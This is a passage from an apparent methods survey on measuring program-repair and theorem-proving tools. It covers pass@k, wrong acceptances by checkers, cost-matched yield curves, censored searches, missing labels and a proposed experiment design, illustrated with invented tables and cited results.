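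Both methods model a single success rate. To predict first-accepted-wrong@k for k larger than the sample pool, a method would have to model the chances of correct and wrong acceptances together, because the wrong share depends on which tasks have a low chance of one and a high chance of the other.

An estimate of 0% can be far too low even when k is smaller than the number of samples. If none of 200 samples for a task is a wrong acceptance, the estimate of any-wrong@100 is 0%. But the true chance of a wrong acceptance on each draw could be as high as 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit), which would make any-wrong@100 78%.

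### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when a single success is enough. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in AlphaCode, but a wide range of temperatures gave similar results.

A curve that uses the best temperature at each k combines results from different settings, so its rise isn't due to budget alone. The temperature that gives the highest pass@k may also produce more wrong acceptances. Measuring pass@k and wrong acceptances on the same pool at one temperature avoids these problems, and repeating the measurement at other temperatures shows which setting gives the best balance between them.

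### Attempts that depend on each other

Shuffling makes sense only if the attempts could have come in any order. Kazdan and colleagues therefore leave repair guided by test feedback out of their model. If an agent writes its seventh patch in response to the failure of its sixth, the seventh could not have come first.

The usual solution is to count a complete run as one sample, as Brown and colleagues did with their coding agent. The formulas then apply to runs, as long as the runs share no information.

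Tree search often produces attempts that aren't independent. In *ShannonProver* (2026), a system that writes proofs about cryptography, a new agent can take over from a stalled one at a shared checkpoint, with a record of the strategy that failed. The whole search therefore counts as one independent sample, and measuring its chance of success requires repeating it from the start.

A long search cut short can differ from a search run with a smaller budget. Bodla and Yang's tree search generated more proofs for each suggested step when its budget was larger, so the first 32 attempts of its 128-attempt search would cover fewer suggestions than its 32-attempt search did. Each budget needs its own runs unless the search behaves the same way at every budget.

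### Tools with a fixed order

A deterministic enumerative tool tries its candidates in the same order every time, so pass@k, which assumes random draws, does not apply to it. Shuffling its log would remove the order its developers designed.

The triangle program shows the difference. Of its four candidates, the first fails the tests, the second and third pass but are wrong, and the fourth is correct. The table compares the formula, which assumes a random order, with what the tool does.

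| Candidates tried | Formula: correct / wrong / nothing | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% / 50% / 25% | nothing |
| 2 or more | 33% / 67% / 0% | wrong patch |

For a deterministic tool, the nearest equivalent to pass@k is to cut the log at each budget and record what the tool would have returned by then. Each task gives a definite result at each budget, and averaging these over tasks gives one curve for correct answers and one for wrong answers. This works if the budget doesn't change the order in which the tool tries candidates. The uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since rerunning the tool on the same task adds no information.

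For a randomized tool such as GenProg, each run with a new seed is one sample, and k is the number of runs. GenProg's ten parallel trials per bug give k = 10. If a user takes the patch from whichever trial finishes first, the random-order formula may be inaccurate, because wrong patches might take more or less time to find than correct ones.

### What an equal k makes equal

Comparing two tools at the same k gives each the same number of draws. This is a fair comparison of models when the attempts are otherwise the same, as in the study by Campos and colleagues, where every model got the same prompts, bugs and tests.

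Using the same k doesn't always give the checker the same number of chances to accept a wrong output. At k = 10, a model that writes one patch per attempt submits ten candidates, while an agent that can run the tests up to 25 times per attempt may submit 250. If each submission has a 1% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 9.6% for the model and 92% for an agent that submits 250.

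Models compared at the same k can also differ in cost per attempt. Brown and colleagues paid about 24 times as much per attempt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

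## Cost-matched curves and study designs that separate budget from tool

Tools given the same number of attempts can still differ in cost. Bodla and Yang's tree search, for example, used fewer tokens per attempt than plain sampling. A fairer comparison plots two curves against cost for each tool, one for correct yield (the share of all tasks that end in a correct answer) and one for wrong yield. Each point on a curve stands for one budget, and its cost is the average amount spent per task, including tasks that ended without an answer.

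### Drawing the curves

The invented tool with ten tasks from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose each candidate costs one cent.

| Limit per task | Average cost per task | Correct yield | Wrong yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 7.8 cents | 30% | 10% |
| 20 cents | 13.2 cents | 30% | 20% |
| 50 cents | 24.0 cents | 40% | 30% |

All three rows come from the same log. The first comes from cutting off every search at its tenth candidate. The average search uses fewer candidates than the limit because the tool stops when the checker accepts one.

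Leaving out failed searches makes the tool look much cheaper than it is. With the 50-cent limit, the searches that ended in a correct answer cost 37 cents in total, or about 9 cents per correct answer. But the tool spent $2.40 on all ten tasks, which is 60 cents per correct answer.

Comparing tools at equal limits can also be unfair to a tool that stops early. Iyengar simulated early stopping with data from CodeContests. At the largest limit, stopping at the first accepted program used 75% of the budget and solved almost as many tasks as using all of it (15.2% compared with 15.3%). Using the unused budget on unsolved tasks raised the share of tasks solved to 16.0%.

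### Equal cost and equal yield

Here are two more invented tools, each tested on 100 tasks:

| Average cost per task | Tool A: correct / wrong | Tool A: wrong share | Tool B: correct / wrong | Tool B: wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 18 / 2 | 10% | 30 / 4 | 12% |
| $4 | 30 / 6 | 17% | 50 / 14 | 22% |
| $20 | 50 / 25 | 33% | 58 / 30 | 34% |

At every budget, tool B gives more wrong answers than tool A, and a larger share of its answers are wrong. But for the same number of correct answers, B gives fewer wrong ones. When each tool has given 30 correct answers, A has given 6 wrong ones and B has given 4. At 50 correct answers, A has given 25 wrong ones and B has given 14.

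The two readings disagree because B reaches harder tasks than the other tool for the same money. When each tool has spent $4 per task, B is working on these harder tasks, and more of its answers to them are wrong.

A team committed to spending $4 per task gets 20 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones from B than from A. It should choose B unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times the benefit of a correct one. If 30 correct answers are enough, the team can run B for $1 per task and get fewer wrong answers than it would from A for $4.

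Comparing the tools at equal yield has limits too. The 30 tasks that A solves may not be the same 30 that B solves, and nobody can compare the tools at 58 correct answers unless A reaches that number.

### Searches that ran out of time

When a search reaches its limit without an answer, statisticians call the result censored, because a longer run might have accepted a correct or an incorrect candidate.

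Small changes in the time limit can change a tool's score. In *MerLean-Prover*, Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) used FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, to test a prover built on Claude Opus 4.7. The prover solved nine theorems within the benchmark's 4-hour limit and a tenth theorem in 4 hours and 40 minutes.

Whether a prover finishes within a time limit also depends on luck. Eight runs of the prover on the Banach–Stone theorem took between 3.27 and 4.40 hours, so a 4-hour limit would count some of them as failures. An earlier trial run on the same theorem took 17 hours. Repeated runs give a run-time distribution, the share of runs finished by each point in time.

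When a tool can return wrong answers, a search can end with a correct or a wrong acceptance, and under the first-accept rule a wrong acceptance rules out a correct one. Statisticians call these competing risks. For each kind of ending, they plot the share of searches that have ended that way by each point in time. If every search had the same limit, these curves are the correct yield and the wrong yield, and counting is enough to compute them.

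Simple counts give misleading yields if some searches had less time than others. Suppose a team starts 100 searches. In the first hour, 20 end in a correct acceptance and 10 in a wrong one, leaving 70. A machine then crashes and stops 40 of these. The other 30 run for a second hour, in which 6 end correctly and 6 wrongly. A simple count gives a correct yield of 26% and a wrong yield of 16% after two hours. But of the searches that got a second hour, 20% ended correctly and 20% wrongly. Applying those rates to all 70 searches left after the first hour gives estimates of 34% and 24%.

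This correction assumes that the crash was unrelated to the tasks. If someone had instead stopped the 40 searches that looked hopeless, the estimates would be too high.

Another mistake is to treat searches that ended in a wrong acceptance as unfinished. Suppose 4 of 10 searches end in a wrong acceptance in the first hour, and 3 of the other 6 end in a correct one in the second. The yield of correct acceptances is 30%. Kaplan–Meier, a standard method for censored data, would give 50% if the analyst entered the wrong acceptances as censored, because censoring treats those four searches as if they could still succeed, even though they ended when the tool returned a wrong patch.

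### Which unit of cost to use

The same tools can rank differently by time and by cost. Costs are available for MerLean-Prover and OpenGauss, another prover tested on FormalQualBench, on four of the theorems that both solved. MerLean-Prover took 200 minutes and cost $213, while OpenGauss took 240 minutes and cost $56. MerLean-Prover rereads a lot of stored text, which is quick but still costs money. OpenGauss used an older version of Claude, so the difference doesn't come only from how the two provers work.

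Iyengar examined the choice of unit more systematically, by pricing each sample from a language model as

(number of parameters)^γ × output tokens

The exponent γ controls how much more a large model costs than a small one. The table gives the cost of one Llama-3-70B sample as a multiple of the cost of one Llama-3-8B sample. The first value is Iyengar's figure for CodeContests, and the others are calculated from it using the formula.

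| γ | What the price resembles | Price of one 70B sample | Loss from always using the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | computation | 10.7 | 0.9 points |
| 0.7 | fees that rise more slowly than model size | about 5.6 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | waiting time | about 3.6 | none |
| 0 | the same fee per token for every model | about 1.2 | none |

To get the losses in the last column, Iyengar used half of the 140 CodeContests tasks to estimate how often three models write correct programs and how often the public tests accept wrong ones. A planning method then used these estimates to choose models and numbers of samples for budgets from 4 to 256 units per task. Iyengar scored these choices and several fixed rules on the other half. The loss is how many percentage points a rule falls below the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets and ten random splits of the tasks.

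Always using the strongest model is therefore the best rule at some prices but not at others, even with the same programs and test results. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost was best when every model had the same fee per token, but lost 3.3 to 4.7 points at every other price. The planning method never lost more than 0.62 points.

The differences can be much larger. On a set of maths problems with a simulated checker, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on average when the budget was measured in computation. The smallest budget didn't cover even one sample from the 70B model, but it covered three from the 8B model, which solved 36% of the tasks.

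These results count only correct answers. A wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the results don't show which choice leads to the fewest wrong acceptances. The prices also exclude the cost of running tests, which would be unrealistic for a program like php, with its 8,471 tests. If a study records tokens, test time and waiting time separately, readers can apply their own prices.

### Cost comparisons for provers

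Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) draw curves similar to those above in *h1*. Their program, h1, lets a general-purpose language model edit a Lean file, search Lean's main library and see error messages. When a proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until a validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. They count the problems solved within each spending cap and include unsolved problems in the average cost.

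The table shows some results on 100 research conjectures with known solutions.

| System | Spending cap per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| Google DeepMind's prover agent | $100 | 66 |

Three of these systems each solved 66 problems, so they can be compared at equal yield. Google DeepMind's agent had four times the cap of h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moalla and colleagues infer that the agent uses the same model, but its developers haven't said which model it uses. Each cap is also only an upper limit on what a system spent.

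Counting attempts would not have allowed this comparison. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase can include 50 rounds of work. Results for both provers are reported as pass@1. Token totals can also misrepresent cost, since an output token can cost up to 100 times as much as one the model rereads from storage.

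The h1 experiments also show that leaving out failures lowers the average cost. The average reported for AlphaProof Nexus, a prover from Google DeepMind, covers only successful searches. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, single long attempts by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 by this measure. Including failures raised the average to $138. Reaching at least the same success rate with groups of three independent attempts cost $202, so one longer attempt was cheaper at that level. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

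The choice of problems affects this result. Moalla and colleagues left out a sixth problem because cost per success is undefined when a system never succeeds. AlphaProof Nexus solved that problem, but h1 failed on all 16 attempts. Including it would lower h1's success rate and raise its average cost.

These curves count accepted proofs, so they show the correct yield only if the formal statements are faithful. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements from a collection of open problems, it settled eight. It also disproved several misformalised statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing assumption. Counting such a disproof as an answer to the real conjecture would be a wrong acceptance. These disproofs were short, so the wrong yield may rise early and then level off, but confirming this would take a separate curve.

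Leang and colleagues compare provers by attention work, the estimate of computation described two sections earlier. They report results on PutnamBench's 672 problems for several numbers of attempts. The table gives the estimated attention work for each number, assuming the same average attempt length throughout.

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Attention work per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
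| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 | 6 billion | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 64 | 12 billion | 59 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | 32 | 34 billion | 57 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 1,024 | 185 billion | 88 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | 184 | 195 billion | 86 |

With 32 attempts each, Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 57 problems and Pythagoras-Prover solves 48. But Pythagoras-Prover can solve 59 with about a third of the attention computation that Goedel-Prover-V2 needs to solve 57. This advantage almost disappears at larger budgets, which a comparison at a single budget would not show.

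Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 statements about programs, while the strongest rival proved 23.8%. Li and colleagues describe these comparisons as "not compute-matched" and say they lack comparable figures for tokens, fees and processor time. The gap could therefore come from a better method, a larger budget or both.

The reinforcement learning test described earlier does match budgets. The gain ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points across four budgets of between 1 and 32 runs per task.

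### When some labels are missing

A wrong-yield curve requires a label for every accepted candidate, but researchers often can't check them all. *Decided or Open?* proposes a way to test whether the missing labels matter when two repair techniques each return one patch per bug. The method calculates the difference in their success rates for every possible combination of missing labels. If the range excludes zero, the same technique wins whatever the missing labels are, so the comparison is decided; otherwise it is open.

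For example, suppose techniques A and B each return a patch for ten bugs. A has four patches known to be correct and one that passed all tests but nobody has reviewed. B has three known to be correct and two unreviewed. All their other patches are wrong. In the worst case for A, its unreviewed patch is wrong and both of B's are correct, so B leads five to four. In the best case, A leads five to three.

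| Evidence | A's success rate minus B's |
|---|---|
| Current labels | −10 to +20 points |
| One of B's unreviewed patches fails a new test | 0 to +20 points |
| Both of B's unreviewed patches fail | +10 to +20 points |
| Only A's unreviewed patch fails | −10 to +10 points |

More tests can show that a patch is wrong but can't prove that it is correct, so they can decide this comparison only if both of B's unreviewed patches fail. If A had just three patches known to be correct, testing could never decide it. If every unreviewed patch failed, A and B would tie at three each. If only B's failed, A's remaining patch could still be wrong, so someone would have to confirm that it was correct to show that A is better.

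In general, failed tests move the range towards the value it would have if every unlabelled patch were wrong. Researchers can calculate this value before running any tests, and if it is zero, testing alone can't decide the comparison.

The paper applies this method to an archive of 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs from Defects4J, comparing a learned patch selector with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the patches had no label, and the existing labels were enough to decide 12 of the 16 comparisons. The four undecided comparisons included those with the learned selector's closest competitors. Treating every unlabelled patch as wrong would have made the learned selector appear to win three of these four and tie the other.

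New evidence later settled all four comparisons, but it did not always come from testing. One comparison had a value of zero when every unlabelled patch was counted as wrong, and 34.7 hours of testing did not settle it. A rerun that took less than an hour then settled it by showing that the archive had recorded some correct patches as failures.

These four results are fragile, since two to nine wrong labels would be enough to reopen each one. Reopening any of the other 12 would take at least 29. The range applies only to the bugs in the archive, not to a new sample.

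Some archived labels are wrong more often for one model than for another. Language models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. On 51 bugs where the models GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had both produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Errors like these would make GPT-4's correct yield too low compared with RepairLLaMA's, even though the tests were the same for both.

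Missing labels affect the marginal wrong share in a similar way. Suppose a larger budget adds 12 acceptances, of which 3 are correct, 4 are wrong and 5 have no label. The marginal wrong share is then between 33% and 75%. More testing can raise the lower bound, but only confirming that some of the five are correct can reduce the upper bound. Testing alone could therefore show that most of the added answers are wrong, but not that most are right.

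### A design that separates budget from tool

A dose-response comparison needs an experiment that changes the budget while everything else stays the same. It could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks that are new to every tool, and give all tools the same information about them.
2. Fix the checker and the selection rule. For repair, confirm that the test scripts accept the developer's fix and reject the original bug. For proofs, use one version of Lean and the same audit of axioms.
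3. Run each tool at several budgets, at least a factor of ten apart from smallest to largest, with separate runs for each budget if the budget changes how the tool searches.
4. Record every candidate, including rejected ones, with the checker's verdict, the tokens, the processor time and the waiting time.
5. Have a stricter judge label every accepted answer. For a patch, the judge could combine hidden tests with two reviewers who don't know which tool or budget produced it. For a proof, experts would also compare the formal statement with the original problem.
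6. Measure how the wrong share changes with budget within each tool, and only then compare the tools with each other.

Complete logs let other researchers apply a different price or selection rule without repeating the search. If the tool draws independent samples, researchers can also test the checker by removing half the tests and working out what the tool would have returned. If wrong acceptances rise with budget because the checker is weak, the rise should be steeper with fewer tests. This doesn't work for an agent that sees the test results, because it would have written different patches with fewer tests.

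Because a larger budget can never lower the wrong yield under the first-accept rule, a rising wrong yield is no evidence of a dose-response relationship. The wrong share can move in either direction, which makes it a better test. These invented wrong shares show why it should be measured within each tool first:

| | $0.10 per task | $1 per task | $10 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 40% | 50% | – |
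| Newer tool | – | 10% | 20% |

For both tools, spending ten times as much raises the wrong share by 10 percentage points. But someone who had only the older tool's result at $0.10 and the newer tool's at $10 would see the wrong share fall from 40% to 20% and might conclude that more search reduces errors.

The experiment has to be large because the marginal wrong share depends only on the answers that a larger budget adds. With 100 added answers per tool and a share near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points for one tool and about ±14 for the difference between two. If a tenfold increase in budget adds an answer on one task in ten, 100 added answers require 1,000 tasks.

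Suppose three tools each cost an average of $5 per task at the largest budget. Running each once on 1,000 tasks costs $15,000. If they return answers for 60% of the tasks, there are 1,800 answers to label, and two reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on every answer would need 1,200 hours in total. Giving identical patches the same label would save some of this time. Computing costs more for hard proofs. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 cost $38 per problem on a set of advanced algebra problems, and at that rate a single run of one tool on 1,000 problems would cost $38,000.

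If money is short, reviewers can label a random sample of the answers added at each budget. Labelling only the first answers to arrive would leave out the later ones, which matter most for the marginal wrong share.

Even this experiment can't equalise the tools' training, the range of patches they can write, or how easily the same tests detect their mistakes. Converting processor time and tokens into dollars puts old and new tools on one scale, but their ranking at equal cost could change as prices change.

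Researchers can randomly assign a tool's budget, but not its training or search space. The experiment could therefore show that a larger budget raises a particular tool's share of wrong results on these tasks. If two tools still differ at equal cost, anything else that distinguishes them could be the cause.
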